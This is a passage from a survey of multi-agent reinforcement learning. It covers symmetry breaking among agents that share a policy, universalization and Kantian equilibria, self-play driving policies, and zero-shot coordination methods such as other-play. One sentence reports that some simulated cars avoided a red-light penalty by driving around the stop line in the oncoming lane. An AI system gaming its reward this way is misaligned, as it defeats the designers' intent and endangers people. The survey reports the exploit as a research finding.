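With 16 agents, the separate networks did no better than chance in either game. The unlabeled network earned 1/16 when agents had to differ, which is the reward when all 16 make the same choice. Much of the difference between these two designs therefore comes from their default behavior rather than from learning. The labeled network could represent the best solution to both games, but it did worse than random choice whenever agents had to differ.

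Tessera and colleagues attribute this to conflicting gradients. Two agents see the same list of past actions but need to respond differently, so an update that teaches one to choose action A also pushes the other toward it. The agents' gradients did point in partly opposite directions. When the researchers removed the observations and left only the labels, the conflict almost disappeared and the agents learned more. In a one-shot version, with nothing to observe, labeled agents stayed close to the optimum even in large teams.

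Labels tie roles to particular agents. If agent 3 breaks down, no other agent has learned to do its work, and an eleventh agent added to a team of ten has an index that did not appear in training. Labels also change what it means to share a policy, because all agents can then follow the rule "agent 1 takes the reward."

### Letting history break the tie

Agents that share a policy can come to take different roles if they play repeatedly and remember their past choices. For example, two workers can each toss a coin to choose between tasks A and B until their choices differ, and then each repeat its last choice. Both follow the same rule, but one remembers choosing A and the other remembers choosing B. *Learning How to Cooperate* (Crawford and Haller, 1990) studies optimal play in repeated coordination games between players with identical preferences, and includes examples where players use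 precedents in this way to achieve and maintain coordination.

The workers take two rounds on average to choose different tasks. With discount factor γ, their average discounted reward per round is 1/(2 − γ), or 0.91 at γ = 0.9, compared with 0.5 if they keep tossing coins after that. Three workers with three tasks take 2.6 rounds on average to choose different tasks if anyone alone on a task keeps it while the others choose again among the remaining tasks. They take 4.5 rounds on average if everyone chooses again after each failure.

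The same idea works in the dilemma with a payoff of 7. The copies randomize until exactly one defects, and from then on each repeats its partner's last action. This rule is tit-for-tat, which makes the copies alternate after a mismatch. Alternating is a weakness in the standard dilemma but is ideal here. At γ = 0.9, copies that cooperate about 70% of the time until their actions differ receive an average of 3.40 per round, close to the 3.5 from perfect turn-taking.

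Agents need some early rounds before they can use their history to take different roles, so history doesn't help in a single encounter. They must also be able to tell their own past actions from their partners'. In the repeated games of Tessera and colleagues, all agents saw the same list of actions, so an agent without a label couldn't tell which entry was its own.

### Acting or learning in sequence

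If agents choose one after another and each sees the earlier choices, their observations differ and the problem disappears. The second worker takes whichever task the first one left. Fu and colleagues call this an auto-regressive policy. For two agents, it replaces the product π(*a*¹)π(*a*²) with π(*a*¹)π(*a*² | *a*¹).

With *n* agents and *n* tasks, there are *n*! ways to cover all the tasks, and the researchers show that an optimal auto-regressive policy can use each one equally often. When agents act independently, their optimal policies have to stick to a single assignment, since any randomness risks two agents choosing the same task. With four agents, 24 of the 256 joint actions earn a reward. The trained auto-regressive policy found all 24, while separate policies found one.

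In StarCraft, this kind of training produced a tactic that the researchers never saw from independent policies. Two marines stood still and took turns firing at an enemy that always walks toward whoever attacks it, so the enemy walked back and forth between them until it died.

The drawback is that every agent must wait for the ones before it and learn what they did. Training was also slower, particularly with many agents. Someone must also set the order. Patil and colleagues point out that if identical agents have to agree on who goes first by themselves, they again face the problem of taking different roles.

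Agents with separate networks can lower their shared reward by updating at the same time. Taking turns can address this. In an example by Kuba and colleagues, two agents choose numbers and earn the product. Their average choices start at −0.25 and 0.25, and each agent would do better by moving toward the other's sign. If both move by 1 at the same time, the averages become 0.75 and −0.75, and the expected reward falls from −0.06 to −0.56. If the first agent moves to 0.75 before the second responds, the second moves to 1.25 instead, and the expected reward rises to 0.94. The algorithms that Kuba and colleagues built on this idea are guaranteed, in their theoretical form, never to lower the team's return in a round of updates. However, they give up the shared network, so they lose the benefit of pooled experience.

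### Masks and agent-specific weights

Other methods share most of a network and let the rest vary. *Kaleidoscope* (Li, Pan and Zhang, 2024) gives all agents one set of weights and each agent its own mask, which switches some of those weights off. Each agent has a learned threshold for each weight, and the weight stays on if its magnitude exceeds that threshold. The training objective also rewards differences between masks. The algorithm periodically resets some of the weights that every mask has switched off, so that the network doesn't lose capacity.

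The researchers tested the method on eleven scenarios, including simulated robots whose limbs are separate agents. Overall, it did better than full sharing, separate networks and three other ways of sharing part of a network. In a hunting game, predators that shared a full network all chased the same prey, while predators with their own masks split into two pairs and surrounded both prey. The reward for different masks contributed most to the results. Without it, masking lowered performance because each agent had fewer weights to use. A designer who uses this method therefore encourages agents to differ before knowing whether the task requires it.

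HyperMARL does not change the training objective. Each agent has a short code, which a second network, called a hypernetwork, turns into the weights of that agent's policy. Only the resulting policy receives the observation, so no network has to process the code and the observation together. In a task where four agents had to collect different pieces of food, HyperMARL matched separate networks, while a shared network that took agent labels as input performed poorly even with an equal number of parameters.

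The codes also adapted to the task. All pairs of codes started at a cosine distance of 1. When four agents had to reach the same goal, the average distance shrank to 0.88, and when each had its own goal, it ended at 1.01. For small teams, HyperMARL has more parameters than either a shared network or separate ones, although in its main version the number hardly grows with more agents. Tessera and colleagues also describe a newer method, GradPS (2025), that finds individual neurons with conflicting updates, duplicates them, and assigns each duplicate to a group of agents whose updates don't conflict.

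The theoretical need for randomness applies only to anonymous agents, and methods like Kaleidoscope give each agent its own mask, so their agents aren't anonymous. Patil and colleagues object that these methods can't meet that need because they are deterministic once trained, but the need doesn't apply to them. Masks have the same practical limitation as labels, because someone has to assign them and a new agent doesn't have one.

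### Random ranks

Agents can also pick temporary labels at random. Each of *n* agents generates a random string of *k* bits and broadcasts it. If all the strings differ, the agents can sort them, and each takes the task that matches its place in the order. Ten agents with ten bits each succeed 96% of the time, compared with 0.04% when they choose tasks independently. Patil and colleagues proved that no procedure for identical agents with *k* bits each can do better.

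Diamond Attention is a neural network method that lets agents with the same policy take different roles. At every time step, each agent draws a random number between 0 and 1 and shares it. Each agent then ignores those with lower numbers. The agent with the highest number sees only the tasks, while the agent with the lowest also sees every other agent. All agents use the same weights, but they process different information, so they can act differently.

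In the game where players must choose different actions, the method always succeeded, both with two players and two actions and with three players and three actions. Standard shared policies succeeded 50% and 22% of the time, respectively, when they sampled their actions, the same as random choice, and never succeeded when they took their most probable action. Replacing the ranks with dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network, brought no improvement because that kind of noise gives the agents no common order to follow.

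However, the policy did not learn the general rule of taking the task that matches one's rank, which would work for any number of players. After training with two players and three actions, it failed every time with three players, where random choice succeeds 22% of the time. Two players need only two ranks, so the network probably never learned what a third player should do. With five players, training failed even when the researchers added intermediate rewards. Random play then succeeds less than 4% of the time, so the network has few successes to learn from as it searches for the rule by trial and error.

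Results were better in richer environments. A policy trained with four agents also worked with two to eight in tasks where agents spread out over landmarks or collected food. In the food task, a version without the ranks did about as well, because agents in different places already had different observations. In a simplified StarCraft, the ranks lowered the win rate on the training map from 100% to 83%. But the policy won 49.7% of battles on a larger, unseen map, while the versions with dropout or no ranks won none. The agents need a channel that delivers every number within one time step, which may be hard to guarantee in real deployments.

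### Language models facing their own copies

Copies of a language model might find a way to differ without special training, because they can reason about their situation. Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues tested this with 13 models in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (August 2026). Each copy played a single round without communication, knowing only that its counterparts ran the same model. Scores ranged from −1 for the worst joint outcome to 1 for the best, with 0 for doing as well as in the worst symmetric Nash equilibrium. The researchers rotated the names of the actions so that a habit of picking the first option would not look like coordination.

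Most models did well in two-player games that reward matching actions. Mistral 7B and Gemma 3 12B scored between 0.7 and 0.9 in the stag hunt and in a public goods game, where both players benefit if both contribute. Several of the open-weight models, including Gemma 3 12B, scored below −0.5 in games where the players had to choose different actions. In a two-action game with a reward of 1 for differing and 0 for matching, a score of −0.5 means that the copies differed only a quarter of the time, compared with half the time if they had chosen at random. The same reasoning that leads two copies to the same good answer in a stag hunt also leads them to choose the same action when they need to differ.

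The two commercially hosted models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, scored above 0 in nearly all the two-player games. GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in four types of game, including the one that requires different actions. Copies with identical prompts couldn't score that high in that type. In the two-action game above, they would choose different actions at most half the time, for a score of 0. Sinishaw and colleagues describe the copies' information as symmetric, but they queried the copies as Player 1 and Player 2. The stronger models may have used these roles, or the way the payoff table presented them, as a label. If so, the weaker models had the same information but failed to use it.

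Team games were harder. The researchers tested only the 11 open-weight models, which have between 1 and 14 billion parameters, in two teams of two or three agents each. With two actions, eight of these models scored below 0 in coordination games and in games where agents had to avoid crowding a resource. With three actions, nearly all of them scored below 0 in nearly every type of game, including games that reward matching, so difficulty with breaking symmetry can't be the whole explanation. The results are also weak evidence of how larger models would do in teams.

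### When acting differently brings no benefit

Many tasks don't need different roles. HyperMARL brought no clear gain over a shared network in SMAX, a set of StarCraft-like battles with up to 20 units. In the hardest battle, the best win rates were 45% and 42%, a difference well within the margin of error. When agents had to reach different goals but received frequent rewards for getting closer, labeled sharing did about as well as separate networks for teams of two and four. HyperMARL did better only with eight agents.

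Bettini, Kortvelesy and Prorok (2024) found in *The impact of behavioral diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* that diverse teams were better at finding cooperative solutions when rewards were rare. These teams also learned and retained skills that helped them through repeated disruptions. In team play, agents developed useful roles that the researchers had not specified.

*When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?* (2025) studies agents that divide their effort among tasks. It proves that whether diversity among the agents increases the team reward depends on the curvature of the functions that turn individual efforts into that reward. For many reward functions, a simple convexity test is enough to predict whether it does. An algorithm that searched for environments where diversity is rewarded found the kinds of reward that the theory predicts.

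To illustrate the test, suppose two agents each divide one unit of effort between two tasks, and the team earns the lower of the two task scores. If a task's score is the sum of the squared efforts, the team earns 1 when each agent specializes in a different task and 0.5 when both split their effort evenly. If the score is the plain sum of efforts, both arrangements earn 1. If it is the sum of the square roots, so that each agent's effort on a task has diminishing returns, splitting evenly earns 1.41 and specializing earns 1.

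## Agents that differ: what the common policy may depend on

When agents differ in their abilities, positions or payoffs, it is often unclear what it would mean for them to do the same thing. *Cooperation via Universalization in Asymmetric Social Dilemmas* (Grillo, 2026) gives an example in which two people, with incomes of 1 and 3, pay for a public good such as a park. Each chooses how much to contribute and spends the rest privately, and each person's payoff is the total contribution multiplied by that person's private spending. In the only Nash equilibrium, the poorer person contributes nothing and the richer person contributes 1.5, which gives them payoffs of 1.5 and 2.25 respectively.

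Suppose each person instead chooses the amount they would want both to give. If both give *z*, the poorer gets 2*z*(1 − *z*), which is highest at *z* = 0.5, and the richer gets 2*z*(3 − *z*), which is highest at *z* = 1.5. Each wrongly expects the other to give the same amount. If each chooses the share of income that both should give, they agree on one half. But the contributions are again 0.5 and 1.5, the payoffs are 1 and 3, and the poorer person is worse off than when nobody universalizes.

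### Rules that take the situation as input

Everyone can follow the rule "give half your income", even though it requires different amounts from different people. *Universalization and altruism* (Laslier, 2021) notes that Kant's test applies to maxims, which lead to different choices in different circumstances. It therefore models a maxim as a list of actions, one for each role a player might have. In reinforcement learning, the equivalent is a policy that observes the agent's type or role, such as the pricing policy that Vadori's group trained for merchants of different types.

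This repair weakens the test, and a policy that observes too much removes its force altogether:

1. The test compares policies on the assumption that every agent uses the same one.
2. A common policy makes two agents act alike only when they observe the same thing.
3. If each agent observes its own unique index, no two agents ever observe the same thing.
4. One policy can then reproduce any collection of separate policies, as Terry and colleagues proved.
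5. The requirement to share a policy therefore rules out nothing.

Ten agents that each choose between two actions have 1,024 possible joint actions. A deterministic common policy can produce only two of them if the agents observe nothing that distinguishes them, and four if they observe which of two types they belong to. If each agent observes a unique index, the policy can produce all 1,024.

If the common policy can depend on an agent's index, the agents also no longer agree on which policy is best. Without labels, all agents in a symmetric game prefer the same common policy. Once the policy can treat agents differently, each agent prefers one that favors itself.

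Kant's test faces an old objection of the same kind. People who want to break a promise may be unable to will that everyone break promises, but they can easily will that everyone with their exact name, birthday and debts do so, since that rule applies to nobody else. Elizabeth Anscombe objected in 1958 that the test gives no result until someone settles which descriptions of an act are relevant. Software has the advantage that a program's inputs are on record, so anyone can check how narrow its rule is. But the inputs don't determine how narrow the rule should be, and an exact starting position can identify an agent as surely as an index.

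### Drawing the roles at random

Agents can agree on a policy more easily if they choose it before they know which role they will have. Laslier describes the construction for two players. Chance assigns the roles with equal probability, and each player chooses a plan (*a*₁, *a*₂) that gives an action for each role. Against a partner with the plan (*b*₁, *b*₂), the expected payoff is

½ *u*₁(*a*₁, *b*₂) + ½ *u*₂(*b*₁, *a*₂),

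where *u*₁ and *u*₂ are the payoffs of the two roles. This new game is symmetric even if the original was not. When both players use the same plan, each expects half the sum of the two payoffs, so to universalize is to maximize the total.

Emmons and colleagues call this situation the veil of ignorance, after the philosophy of John Rawls and John Harsanyi, and expect it to be common among AI systems that share source code or learned parameters. In their example, two robots on one team find a resource that only one can use. The resource is worth 6 to a robot with high need and 4 to a robot with low need. Each robot is equally likely to have either need, and only that robot knows which it has. If both act cautiously, one of them gets the resource at random. If only one acts aggressively, it takes the resource, and if both do, they destroy it.

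A policy that ignores need can earn the team at most 5 on average, by always being cautious. If the policy observes the robot's need, it can raise the average to 5.04 by being aggressive one sixth of the time when need is high and cautious otherwise. (The paper gives 4.28, but its payoffs imply the higher figure.) If the robots also had labels, the first could be aggressive whenever its need is high while the second stayed cautious, for an average of 5.25.

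Assigning roles at random secures agreement on a policy only before the roles are known, because someone who already knows their role may lose under that policy. Suppose two farms lie on one stream. If the upstream farm keeps the water, it earns 4 each season and the downstream farm earns 1. If it releases the water, it earns 1 and the downstream farm earns 7. Two farmers about to draw lots for the farms each expect to earn 2.5 if the upstream farm keeps the water and 4 if it releases it, so both favor release. A farmer who already owns the upstream farm earns 3 less each season by releasing the water.

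Training with shared parameters often redraws each agent's type every episode, but a deployed machine usually keeps the same type. This difference hardly matters to a company that owns every machine and collects the total reward. If the machines have different owners, an owner in the upstream farmer's position has a reason to replace the policy.

Universalizing behind the veil resembles altruism because it maximizes a sum, but Laslier shows that it is a stricter condition. He considers universalizers, who put weight κ on what they would get if their partner used the same plan and the rest on their ordinary payoff. Any symmetric equilibrium among universalizers is also an equilibrium among altruists who add κ times their partner's payoff to their own, but the converse is false. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 2.5 for a lone defector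 and 0 for the defector's partner, mutual cooperation is stable among altruists from κ = 1/4 but among universalizers only from κ = 1/3. Mutual defection is stable up to κ = 2/3 among altruists but only up to 1/2 among universalizers. The thresholds differ because altruists consider changing the action in only one role at a time, while universalizers also consider changing the actions in both roles at once.

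### Changing everyone's action in the same way

Roemer's approach to unlike agents, as Grillo explains, compares changes in actions instead of the actions themselves. It doesn't need random roles. At a multiplicative Kantian equilibrium, no agent would want everyone to multiply their action by the same factor. At an additive one, no agent would want everyone to add the same amount to their action. If each agent's action always helps the others, or always harms them, these equilibria are efficient, meaning nobody can gain unless somebody else loses.

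In the public-good game, suppose both people multiply their contributions *z*₁ and *z*₂ by α. The poorer person then gets α(*z*₁ + *z*₂)(1 − α*z*₁). The factor α = 1 is best for that person only if the derivative there, (*z*₁ + *z*₂)(1 − 2*z*₁), is zero, so *z*₁ = 0.5. The same calculation gives *z*₂ = 1.5 for the richer person. Each again contributes half their income, and the poorer person again does worse than at the Nash equilibrium. No additive Kantian equilibrium exists in this game.

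*Three Barriers to Kantian Cooperation under Inequality* (Sloev and Lianos, 2026) works out when this happens, using the logarithms of the same payoffs. The poorer person gains from the multiplicative equilibrium only if the richer one's income is less than 5/4 of their own. When inequality is just above this threshold, a small transfer beforehand can leave both better off than at the Nash equilibrium.

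The result also depends on what people multiply. Sloev and Lianos consider scaling private spending instead of contributions, although each determines the other. Many outcomes are then Kantian equilibria, including one in which both people spend the same amount privately. With incomes of 1 and 3, the richer person pays for the whole public good in this outcome, and both get a payoff of 2. The richer person would get 2.25 in the Nash equilibrium. Sloev and Lianos claim that the richer person does better in this outcome than in the Nash equilibrium, but with this payoff function that is true only up to an income ratio of about 2.4.

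The same choice arises in climate policy, as Sloev and Lianos show in *The Scale of Universalization in Multiplicative Kantian Equilibrium* (2026). Two countries cut emissions, and each gets the total cut minus its own spending. The first country can make cuts more cheaply. At the Nash equilibrium, the countries get 1.50 and 1.80. If they universalize proportional changes in emission cuts, they get 2.19 and 1.83. If they universalize proportional changes in spending, each gets 2.03. The Nash equilibrium is the same whether choices are measured in tons or dollars, because only one country changes its choice at a time.

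Itai Sher raised this problem in 2020 and concluded that the theory needs a morally privileged way to measure actions. Roemer accepted that the theory depends on how actions are measured, but replied that finding the relevant symmetry is part of moral reasoning. Sloev and Lianos show why symmetric examples hide the issue. If identical agents act alike and all switch to the same new scale, the equilibrium condition stays the same.

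### Equal gains

Grillo proposes comparing strategies by their consequences instead of their actions. Strategies count as alike if together they give every player the same gain over the Nash equilibrium. Each player considers which strategy to choose if the others chose strategies that made all gains equal. Every player's payoff then rises with everyone else's, so they all want the largest common gain. The table compares the resulting outcome with the others in the public-good game, listing the poorer person's figure first.

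| What counts as doing the same | Contributions | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (Nash equilibrium) | 0 and 1.5 | 1.5 and 2.25 |
| Giving the same share of income | 0.5 and 1.5 | 1 and 3 |
| Spending the same amount privately | 0 and 2 | 2 and 2 |
| Gaining equally over the Nash equilibrium | 0.19 and 1.81 | 1.63 and 2.38 |

Only equal gains make both agents better off than at the Nash equilibrium. Grillo proves that the method never leaves anyone worse off than at the Nash equilibrium, and that its outcome is efficient under standard conditions on the possible payoffs.

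The guarantee requires equal gains, so payoffs must be comparable between people. Artificial agents have numerical rewards, but the scale is often arbitrary. Doubling one agent's rewards changes which outcome gives equal gains, even though the agent's preferences stay the same. The method also treats the Nash equilibrium as a fair starting point. In the example, the poorer person's advantage from contributing nothing carries over into the cooperative outcome, and Grillo acknowledges that an equal division is less compelling when the starting point is unfair.

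Grillo's second result allows gains in any fixed proportions. Agents who agree on an efficient target that benefits everyone can reach it by treating strategies as alike when they bring everyone the same fraction of the way there. Sloev and Lianos (2026), in *The Full Pareto Frontier as Kantian Equilibria*, found similar freedom in Roemer's theory. They give each agent a baseline action and scale only the amount above it. Any efficient outcome in which everyone's action is above zero is a multiplicative Kantian equilibrium for some set of baselines. For example, the equal-gain outcome in the table becomes one with baselines of 0.0575 and 1.6225.

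This resembles the problem with a unique index, although the outcomes must still be efficient. The choice of target or baseline determines the direction in which the agents move, and universalization how far they go. Grillo concedes that agreeing on a target itself requires some coordination.

### Driving policies that observe their own traits

Self-driving research offers the largest experiments with a common policy for unlike agents. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025), from Apple, trains one network to control every car, truck, cyclist and pedestrian in a simulator called GIGAFLOW, with up to 150 agents in each simulated world. The network receives the agent's physical characteristics and its reward weights, such as the penalties for collisions, running red lights or braking hard. The simulator draws these weights separately for each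 agent, so some drivers are cautious, others tend to run red lights, and a few will drive against the traffic. An agent doesn't observe other agents' goals or traits, so it has to cope with drivers it can't predict.

After training on 1.6 billion kilometers of simulated driving and no human driving data, the policy beat the best specialized systems on three benchmarks. In simulation, it averaged more than 3 million kilometers between incidents.

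Each agent learns from its own reward, so this is not universalization, and the common policy contains rules that few people would want everyone to follow. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) trained similar policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia, with a collision penalty whose weight ranged from 0 to 1. Drivers with a low weight largely ignored collisions. In effect, the policy includes the maxim "if you don't mind crashing, take the risk", which is universal only in form. Even when tested with all the penalties set to their maximum, the policies did much worse than GIGAFLOW's, scoring about 30 out of 100 on one benchmark, compared with 93. Some cars avoided the red-light penalty by driving around the stop line in the oncoming lane.

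The weights come from continuous ranges, so hardly any two drivers observe the same traits, and in principle the network could learn a different behavior for each driver. In practice it has to work for whichever traits the program draws next, and neural networks tend to respond similarly to similar inputs. The learned behavior therefore depends heavily on which traits are common in training. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) notes that with conditioning on reward weights, the designer chooses a distribution of rewards instead of a single reward.

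*SHRED* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shares only part of the policy across agent types. Vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists share the layers that interpret the scene, but each type has its own memory and output layers, rewards and physics. A vehicle's collision penalty doubles if it hits a pedestrian. SHRED also normalizes the learning signal separately for each type, because the most common type could otherwise dominate training. On a test of how closely simulated traffic resembles real traffic, SHRED scored 0.631, GIGAFLOW 0.619 and a version of SHRED without the separate components 0.604. That version also gave all types the same rewards and physics, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separating the policies.

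### Deciding which agents should share

Engineers usually group agents by obvious categories such as vehicle type. *On Symmetry for Characterizing Agent Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Systems* (Wang and Lawry, 2026) gives an exact alternative, in which two agents have the same structural type if some relabeling of agents, states, actions and observations puts one in the other's place and relabels the values of every possible policy in the same way. This classification depends only on the game and the permitted relabelings, not on what the agents have learned.

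One principled limit on what a common policy may observe could be to let it depend on an agent's structural type but not on its name. The two identical taxis would then have to toss coins, since they have the same type. The limit disappears if every agent differs slightly from the rest. Cars with slightly different brakes, for example, would each have their own type, which again amounts to a unique index.

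Measuring how much agents differ avoids this problem. Hu, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish five ways agents can differ: what they observe, how the world affects them, how they affect the world, what rewards they receive and how they act. To measure a difference, they train an auxiliary network on data from the agents' own training and compare its internal representations of two agents across many situations. Their algorithm, HetDPS, periodically clusters the agents by these differences, and each cluster shares one policy.

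HetDPS matched or beat the other sharing methods on every task tested, including one where 15 or 30 agents had to reach landmarks of their own color. It trained at 71% of the speed of full sharing. In the harder StarCraft battles with mixed units, the measured differences between agents closely matched the unit types. In the easier battles the two often didn't match, and on one map different kinds of unit tended toward the same policy. Identical units also came to differ as they took on separate roles. Clusters based on such measurements therefore partly reflect a division of labor that training has already produced, so they aren't an independent standard for deciding which agents should share a policy.

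## Conventions that fail with independently trained partners

A convention, such as swerving right when two cars meet on a narrow road, is one of several equally good ways to coordinate, and it works only if everyone follows it. Chance events during training decide which convention a team adopts, so separate training runs can end in different ones. This didn't matter for most of the teams described so far, because their members learned together. Cars from different manufacturers are trained separately, so one may swerve right and the other left.

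### The lever game

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game in which two players each pull one of ten levers. If they pull the same lever, they receive its payoff, and otherwise they get nothing. Nine of the levers look alike and pay 1, and the tenth pays 0.9.

Self-play looks for the policy *x* with the highest *V*(*x*, *x*). The maximum is 1, which a policy achieves by always pulling the same one of the nine identical levers. Small random differences at the start of training determine which one. Copies from the same run then match every time, but agents from two separate runs match only one time in nine, for an average payoff of 0.11. Self-play that reaches its optimum never chooses the 0.9 lever, even though agents from separate runs would do far better with it. Both could find it independently because it is the only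 lever with that payoff.

Researchers detect such conventions with cross-play, in which they pair agents from separate training runs. If the runs produce policies *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, the self-play score is the average of *V*(*x*ᵢ, *x*ᵢ), and the cross-play score is the average of *V*(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ) over pairs from different runs. A large gap between the scores means the agents rely on habits their partners don't share. Zero-shot coordination is the goal of doing well with independently trained partners from the first encounter.

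### Training with a relabeled partner

Other-play, the remedy that Hu and colleagues propose, uses the symmetries of the game. A symmetry φ is here a relabeling of states, observations and actions that leaves the rules and rewards unchanged. Swapping two levers that pay 1 is a symmetry, but swapping one of them with the 0.9 lever is not. Applying φ to a policy *x* gives a relabeled policy φ(*x*). If *x* pulls lever 3 and φ swaps levers 3 and 7, then φ(*x*) pulls lever 7. Other-play maximizes

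E[ *V*(*x*, φ(*x*)) ],

where the average is over all symmetries φ, each equally likely. In practice, each agent sees the game through its own random relabeling, drawn anew every episode, and an ordinary self-play algorithm does the rest.

Suppose a policy pulls the 0.9 lever with probability *q*. Its relabeled partner does too, but whenever the partner pulls one of the other nine, it is equally likely to be any of them. The objective is therefore

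0.9*q*² + (1 − *q*)²/9,

which is highest at *q* = 1. The distinct lever would still be the best choice if it paid only 0.12.

Hu and colleagues also tested other-play on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. The team builds one stack per color by playing cards in order from 1 to 5, for at most 25 points, and the third misplayed card ends the game. A player can hint by pointing out all of a partner's cards of one color or one number. The five colors are interchangeable, so all 120 permutations of them are symmetries.

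For each training method, the researchers trained 12 agents with four network designs. In the helper task listed in the table, an agent learns to predict whether its own cards are safe to play or discard.

| Training method | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
| Base method | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| With other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| With the helper task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| With both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

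The self-play scores are almost identical, so they don't predict how well the agents will play with independently trained partners. In one failed pairing under the base method, an agent hinted the fifth color to mean "discard your first card", but its partner understood it as "play your second card". Other-play removes conventions that depend on a particular color, but other conventions can survive. One agent trained with it used a hint of any color to mean "play your fifth card", which stays the same however the colors are permuted.

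### Universalizing the training method

Hu and colleagues ask which learning rule designers should agree on if they will build their agents independently. This applies universalization to training methods instead of policies, with each designer considering how well the agents would do together if everyone used the same method. Let *W*(*A*, *B*) be the average score when an agent trained by method *A* meets one trained by method *B*. The designers want the method with the highest *W*(*A*, *A*). In the lever game, self-play achieves a *V*(*x*, *x*) of 1 in every run but a *W*(*A*, *A*) of only 1/9.

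The question is interesting only if the designers have no common names for the levers, because otherwise they could agree on "pull lever 3" and always get 1. Without common names, a method that picks one of the identical levers is equally likely to pick any of them. Hu and colleagues argued that under this assumption other-play has the highest possible *W*(*A*, *A*), and that no designer could gain by being the only one to switch methods.

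Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, found that this argument assumes that all policies that maximize the other-play objective work well together, which isn't always true. In their counterexample, the players choose between two levers twice, and see each other's first choice before making the second. The reward is 1 for matching and -1 for failing to match. In the first round they can only guess. If they match, they can coordinate in the second round by both repeating their choice or by both switching. If they don't, they have to guess again.

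Two "repeat" agents average 0.5 points over the game, and so do two "switch" agents. Both policies are optimal under other-play, since relabeling the levers doesn't affect either. But if a "repeat" agent is paired with a "switch" agent, they always choose different levers after an initial match and average −0.5. If training produces each policy half the time, the average cross-play score is 0.

Treutlein and colleagues formalize the problem as a label-free coordination game, in which the players are designers and their strategies are learning algorithms. Each designer receives a randomly relabeled copy of the same game, trains a full team on it, and contributes one member. These members then play together in the original game, and every designer receives the resulting score. The label-free coordination problem is to find the algorithm with the highest expected score when every designer uses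 it.

Treutlein and colleagues proposed other-play with tie-breaking as a solution to the label-free problem. Each designer trains several policies with other-play, scores them with a function all the designers have agreed on, and keeps the one with the highest score. In the experiments, this function was a neural network with fixed random weights that assigned a number to each record of play. Before scoring, the program rewrote each record so that its labels didn't affect the result. Treutlein and colleagues proved that, with a suitable tie-breaking rule, the method solves the label-free problem and no designer gains by being the only one to abandon it. With up to 32 candidate policies per designer, cross-play scores came close to the optimum in two small games.

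They nevertheless consider this solution unsatisfactory, because agreeing on an arbitrary random network is itself an arbitrary convention, which the designers were supposed to avoid. Preferring simple policies would be a more natural way to select "repeat" over "switch", but it doesn't always help. In another of their games, one player has an extra task at the end, which distinguishes the two players. Other-play then makes one particular player switch levers after a failed match, although nothing about the extra task explains why it should be that player. A policy in which both choose at random would be more sensible, but it scores lower under the other-play objective, so no tie-breaking rule can select it.

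As with policies that observe a unique index, requiring all designers to use the same method doesn't rule out arbitrary choices if the method can contain them. For example, all designers could adopt the method "Everyone should use this code with random seed 42," which would make even plain self-play agents compatible. Treutlein and colleagues therefore propose that designers may share high-level ideas but not code, parameters or seeds, though they concede that the line between the two is vague.

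Designers who share only an idea will write programs that differ in many small ways. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested whether such differences matter for other-play. They built 22 versions of one program, which differed in details such as network type and learning-rate schedule, and kept the 11 that learned to play competently. In Yokai, another cooperative game, agents averaged 4.89 in cross-play with agents from the same version and 4.85 with agents from different versions. The difference was well within the margin of error. All the versions came from one team and shared a base algorithm, so programs that separate teams build from a written description might differ more.

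### Looking for more symmetries

Relabeling the colors in Hanabi can't remove every convention, and designers may not know the symmetries of a more complicated game. *Expected Return Symmetries* (Muglich, Forkel and colleagues, 2025) addressed both problems with a broader class of relabelings that agents can learn from play. An expected return symmetry turns every optimal self-play policy into another optimal one, even if it doesn't preserve the rules of the game. For example, suppose two players earn the same total reward whether both choose 0 or both choose 1, but pass through different states on the way. Swapping the actions turns one optimal convention into the other, but it isn't an ordinary symmetry because it changes how the game unfolds. The definition covers only policies that sometimes explore, so a relabeling must also work in situations that optimal play never reaches.

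In the Hanabi experiment, each agent first trained six self-play policies and searched for relabelings that preserved their scores. It then trained with other-play on the 11 best relabelings. These agents averaged 21.64 in cross-play, compared with 8.61 for other-play with all 120 color permutations and 4.02 for plain self-play. Their self-play score was still 23.74. The cross-play score is close to the 22.07 that Hu's group reached in 2020, but that method required knowledge of the color symmetries and used a helper task designed for Hanabi.

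The benefit was much less clear in OvercookedV2, a version of the soup-making game in which the cooks have different information. The average cross-play score rose from 6.74 to 15.8, but the self-play score fell from 162 to 28. The gap between the two scores narrowed mostly because the agents became worse at playing with their own training partners.

The method also can't fix the two-lever game, because no relabeling of levers and observations turns "repeat" into "switch". Adding a third identical lever solves the problem. If the players match in the first round, repeating is the only choice that stands out, because the other two levers are interchangeable. If they don't match, both can take the lever that neither pulled, so they always match in the second round. With 1 point per match and no penalty, they average 4/3 points over the two rounds.

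If all the options are identical and there is only one round, relabeling them leaves agents no basis for choosing the same one. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) addresses such cases by letting agents observe what their partner is attending to, which they use to choose the same card without explicit communication.

### A written rule for language models

Language models come closer to the setting that Treutlein and colleagues prefer, because their developers can share a principle in plain words. Models also share many labels, since they all know what "left", "first" and "red" mean. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this is enough for models from different companies to coordinate.

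In one example game, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. The pair gains 10 points for a right guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can signal by turning a light on or off, which uses no points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal. Either player can also stop the game for a small reward. Using the light earns 10 points if both players interpret it the same way, but averages 0 if they are equally likely to interpret it the same way or oppositely. Removing the wall guarantees a net gain of 5 points.

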